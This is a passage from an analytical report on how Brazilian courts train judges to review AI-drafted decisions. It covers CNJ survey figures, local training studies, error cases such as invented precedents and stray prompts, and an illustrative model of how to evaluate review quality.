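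In the corrected figures, 18 courts answered that the question did not apply because their AI was not generative. Of the other 33, fewer than half had the automatic log that the resolution requires, 13 had no specific record and 4 were developing one. Without a log, a court does not know which judges draft with AI, so it can't easily tell who needs training.

| Finding | Number | What it counts |
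|---|---|---|
| Offered training in generative AI during 2024 | 59 of 118 (50%) | Replies, some of them from the same court |
| Offered full training to a system's users | 56 of 157 (36%) | AI projects, including 38 not yet in production |
| Gave personal accounts as the licensing model | 12 of 51 (23.5%) | Courts |
| Log generative AI use in decisions automatically | 16 of 51 (31%) | Courts, including 18 that answered "not applicable" |
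| Have no formal guidance on personal use of generative AI | 23 of 51 (45%) | Courts |

The lack of guidance stands out because 46 of the same 51 courts told the CNJ that they encouraged generative AI at least moderately. Training was also the help that courts most often requested from the CNJ, which makes the fate of the national curriculum more disappointing.

In the CNJ's ranking, the courts' concern about content errors and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact) was "very high", but their concern about inadequate human supervision was only "moderate". The two are hard to separate, since an invented precedent gets into a judgment only when the person checking the draft misses it. One explanation is that IT staff filled in most of the forms, and they see the software's faults every day but rarely watch a judge read a draft.

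The courts reported all these figures themselves, and they have some reason to look good to the council that supervises them. More importantly, the CNJ asked what training courts offered and published no count of the judges who completed a course.

Some courts may soon have data on individuals. In April 2026, the labour court for Rio Grande do Sul (TRT4) was drafting a form for people at the court to declare their use of AI and of external tools, and to state what training they needed, according to its *Ata de reunião Subcomitê de tecnologia da informação e comunicações* (2026). If the court also asked which courses people had completed, it could compare training with use, which none of the national surveys allows.

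Newer CNJ data cover judges and show that only 5.5% of them systematically disclose when they use AI, according to Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Disclosure is optional, and a judge who doesn't disclose may still check every line, but researchers can seldom tell from a judgment whether there was an AI draft.

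## What is known about the effect of training on human review

Brazilian court schools have taught generative AI since at least 2023, but there is little evidence on whether their courses make judges better at checking AI drafts. The two Brazilian studies closest to the question give reasons to expect a benefit but do not measure it. Errors in published decisions show that review sometimes fails, but not whether a course would have prevented them.

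### What Brazilian researchers have measured

The most detailed figures come from Tocantins, whose court school is ESMAT. *Inteligência artificial generativa e formação judicial no Poder Judiciário* (Pretto and Araujo, 2026) reports 38 courses and events on AI between 2023 and March 2026, with 2,465 participations. Staff accounted for 1,794 of these, magistrates for 169 and other people for 502. The court has 112 magistrates, so the 169 participations could mean that all of them attended at least once, or that about thirty attended five or six times each.

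Participations rose from 321 in 2024 to 1,648 in 2025, mainly because ESMAT began to offer distance courses. The subjects also changed, from introductions to ChatGPT in 2023 to prompt writing in 2024 and later to more specialised topics such as public procurement and health. All this describes what the school offered and how many places people took up. Pretto and Araujo say they do not try to prove that training improves the court's performance. They reviewed the literature and proposed ways it might, such as by speeding up routine work and improving legal research. They also argue that users must learn to verify AI output and find its gaps. This is sensible, but it remains a hypothesis about what the courses achieve.

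Their article is preparatory work for a doctoral thesis on ESMAT's AI laboratory, which opened in September 2025. The thesis is to assess the laboratory's effect on the speed of the court's proceedings. Speed matters to the parties, but it is a poor measure of review, because a judge who signs drafts unread will finish sooner than one who checks every citation. Pretto and Araujo write that productivity alone cannot show whether the training works. The thesis would need to measure checking separately to determine whether any gain in speed came from efficiency or from less careful review.

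*Do Malhete ao Código*, by Rocha, Silva and colleagues, addresses the problem of review more directly. Four of the five authors work at ENFAM and the fifth works at the CNJ. The paper warns that popular chatbots can lead to "viés de automação" (automation bias), a term absent from the course programmes, but it does not test whether a course reduces this bias.

A 2022 survey by Prado and colleagues had 688 participants. Of the judges surveyed, 87.5% had taken no specific AI course at a judicial school and 57.3% felt totally unprepared to decide disputes involving AI. The survey is a weak baseline for courses on reviewing drafts because it predates ChatGPT and covers cases about AI. It also measured how prepared judges felt, and confident judges may miss more errors than nervous ones.

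The most useful proposals from Rocha and colleagues concern monitoring. They recommend that courts track how often people correct AI output and how often they accept it unchanged, and that evaluations follow judges over time to see how courses affect their work. Either would be better than counting participants, though a correction rate is harder to interpret than it seems.

*A Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Judiciário* (Vilar Filho and Marmelstein, 2025) covers training in legal writing with ChatGPT, and its impact, in the federal courts of the 5th Region. Vilar Filho directs the federal judges' school in Ceará. Training that improves writing may not improve review, since a judge can write a clearer judgment with ChatGPT and still miss a false citation in it. No published Brazilian evaluation known as of December 2026 counts the errors judges find before and after a course.

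### Errors that reached published decisions

Error cases are weaker evidence about training than they appear, because only the errors that someone notices become cases, and a few failures don't show how many errors trained and untrained judges miss. The cases are more useful for working out which remedy might have prevented each error.

In November 2023, the CNJ summoned Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in Acre, over a ruling that wrongly attributed past decisions to the Superior Court of Justice. The council called it the first such case in Brazil and gave him 15 days to explain, according to ABS-CBN's *Brazil judge under probe for AI errors in ruling*. Rodrigues replied that a "trusted advisor" had written the ruling with help from AI, and blamed overwork. Neri (2023) recounts in *Juiz supostamente inventou tese com uso do ChatGPT* that the losing lawyer discovered the invented precedents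 and reported them to the inspectorate for the region's federal courts. Néviton Guedes, the head of the inspectorate, then advised judges not to research precedents with generative AI tools that the judiciary's oversight bodies had not approved.

Delegation looks like the main weakness in this case. A course for judges would not have reached the adviser who used ChatGPT, although it might have taught Rodrigues to ask where the citations came from. Assistants need the training at least as much as judges do. Rodrigues blamed overwork, but that explanation deserves some caution because looking up a precedent takes a few minutes and the opposing lawyer did it.

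Better tools could also have helped. If a drafting tool links every precedent to its official text, the adviser can see at once when a citation has no such text. Castro Júnior and Villas Boas argue for a more ambitious shared infrastructure through which courts could authenticate precedents and trace them to their source. This would do more against invented case law than more training on hallucinations, but it would not help when a draft misstates a real precedent.

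In two cruder failures from 2026, court documents appeared with AI prompts still in the text. The first, a February decision from Minas Gerais, acquitted a man on trial for the rape of a 12-year-old girl. The title of the OECD's entry in a monitor of AI incidents, *AI Use in Judicial Decision Leads to Acquittal in Child Rape Case* (2026), attributes the acquittal to AI. But the entry's description, part of which is AI-generated, refers to ChatGPT rewriting parts of the decision, which does not show that the tool chose the outcome. Pedrosa's *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (2026) reported the second case, a September court order from Blumenau, in Santa Catarina.

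Recognising a stray prompt in a decision does not require a 12-hour course. A final reading before signature would catch it, and a simple filter in the court's publishing system might too. The prompt itself does little harm to the parties, but a person who overlooks something so obvious has probably not checked the dates or the evidence either. A filter would remove the prompt without improving the review, so a court that installs one should still ask how the text got past the judge.

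On 5 September 2025, a small-claims appeal panel of the Federal District's court, TJDFT, annulled two judgments because they carried a prominent notice that the AI-assisted text might contain errors. In the first, a case against Banco Inter, the notice was in large red letters and added that a person had checked everything the AI produced. The panel held unanimously that a judge cannot disclaim responsibility in this way, and that the judgment did not clearly show human reasoning about the evidence, according to *Acórdão Nº 2040029*. It sent the case back for a new decision.

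The second case, TJDFT's *Acórdão Nº 2040194*, concerned a customer who lost money to callers posing as the bank's staff. The trial judge had ordered Banco do Brasil to return R$ 8,678.58, half the loss, and both sides appealed. The panel annulled the judgment by majority, while one judge would have decided the appeal in the bank's favour. In both cases the panel raised the notice on its own initiative and did not point to any invented precedent or false fact.

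These rulings therefore show little about how well the trial judges had checked the drafts. A course could teach judges that a warning does not reduce their responsibility, though removing the warning from a template would be quicker. But the rulings may also discourage judges from disclosing that they used AI, which the CNJ's rules do not require them to do. The panel would have had less reason to intervene if a judge had done the same amount of checking but published no warning.

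### What an evaluation would have to count

This example, with invented figures, shows why attendance and correction counts are not enough. Suppose a court's tool produces 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain one serious error each. A judge who catches 60% of the errors lets 20 through. If a course raises that rate to 80%, the judge lets 10 through, halving the number of errors that reach the parties.

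The general formula is:

errors let through = drafts × share with an error × (1 − share of errors caught)

Training mainly affects the last term. Better software affects the second term, but it can also affect the last if judges start to trust it more.

| Invented situation | Drafts with an error | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course, judge catches 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| After the course, judge catches 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
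| Worse tool, judge catches 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Better tool, judge catches 60% | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Better tool and course, judge catches 80% | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Better tool, but judge relaxes and catches 20% | 25 | 5 | 20 |

The judges in the second and third rows each make 40 corrections, but one lets through six times as many errors as the other. A court that recorded only corrections might conclude that they were equally careful. To interpret the correction rate that Rocha and colleagues propose, the court also needs to know how many errors the drafts contained, including those that nobody found. The last row shows a possible effect of automation bias. The tool makes half as many errors as it did before the course, but the judge checks so much less that just as many errors reach the parties.

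If a school plants the errors in the drafts itself, it knows how many there are. It could test judges this way before the course and again afterwards, using different drafts of similar difficulty. Judges may improve simply because they have practised the test, so the school should also assign half the applicants at random to a later course and test them at the same two times. The difference between the groups would then be a fair estimate of the course's effect.

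The study need not be large. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of planted errors that judges catch, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need roughly 80 planted errors in total. In practice it would need somewhat more, because a judge who misses one error is likely to miss others. Two groups of 20 judges, with six errors per judge, would give 120 errors per group. Several of EMERJ's courses have 40 places, so the number of applicants needed to fill one course could be enough to detect an effect of that size, though not a much smaller one.

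The school should score different errors separately, since a judge may learn to look up precedents without getting better at noticing that a summary omits a defence. It should also count the correct passages that judges wrongly change, because a judge who distrusts everything could catch all 50 errors in the example but spoil some of the 950 good drafts.

The timing of a test also affects its result. Judges who know they are being tested will look for errors, and on the last day of a course they have just heard why they should. A second test some months later, with closed cases and a realistic time limit, would be closer to ordinary work, though it would still measure judges' ability more than their usual practice.

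To measure the effect of training on review, a court could have independent readers compare a sample of signed decisions with the case files. The compulsory internal record of AI use would help to select the sample, since its purposes include statistics, monitoring and possible audits, as Queiroz noted. But judges who volunteer for a course may already be more careful than their colleagues, so simply comparing trained and untrained judges could make the training look more effective than it is. Rio's court requires judges to take the course before they can use ASSIS, so it has no untrained users for comparison and would have to test judges before the course.

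### Whether judges have time to use the training

Even a course that passed such a test might change little if judges had no time to apply it. Many turn to AI because they have too many cases. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who moved to a civil court in 2025, called the caseload there "absurd" and said he accepted the post only because he was willing to explore AI (Galf, 2026, *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*). He prepared by talking to colleagues, watching videos and reading, and says he has always insisted that his team check everything.

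His account shows that some judges take review seriously without anyone forcing them to, but it does not show how many errors his team finds. His workload does not seem unusual. *Sobrecarga é o maior desafio do Judiciário para 96% dos juízes brasileiros* (Linkezine, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of Brazilian judges named overload as one of the judiciary's main challenges. That figure measures opinion, and judges have an interest in saying they are overworked, but pressure on that scale probably affects how closely they read a fluent draft.

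In the invented example, if careful review takes six extra minutes per draft, 1,000 drafts require 100 more hours of work. Raising the share of errors the judge catches from 60% to 80% prevents 10 errors, so preventing each one takes ten hours. That is little time for an error that would keep someone in prison, but a lot for one that concerns a small refund. A judge who doesn't have the extra 100 hours will skip some of the checks, however good the course was.

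Delegating the checks to assistants helps only if the judge still checks the work too. If an assistant and a judge each caught 60% of the 50 errors, independently of each other, eight would get through, compared with 20 if the judge relied on the assistant and signed without checking. The Acre ruling suggests how easily this can happen when the judge trusts the adviser.

The best reply to the objection is that courts can make each check faster. The CNJ said in its *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026) that meaningful human supervision depends on technical conditions such as logs, source references and traceability, and recommended these alongside training. If links to sources cut the six extra minutes to one, the 100 hours fall to about 17. Rocha and colleagues likewise combine compulsory human validation with automatic checks against reliable sources.

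But these aids work better for some errors than others. A judge can use a link to quickly spot an invented precedent. Links help much less when a summary leaves out the defendant's best argument, because the judge has to read the defence to know that anything is missing. Detailed logs could show that a judge signed a twelve-page draft after fourteen seconds, but not whether a judge who kept it open for ten minutes was reading it. Close monitoring of how judges work would also raise reasonable concerns about their independence.

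The objection is therefore right about training on its own, and also a reason to change what the courses teach. Judges need to learn which checks the software can do for them and which still require the case file, such as whether a real precedent supports the point the draft cites it for. The court also has to leave them time to open the file. If it uses every hour that AI saves to assign more cases, judges will have little time to apply what they learned.
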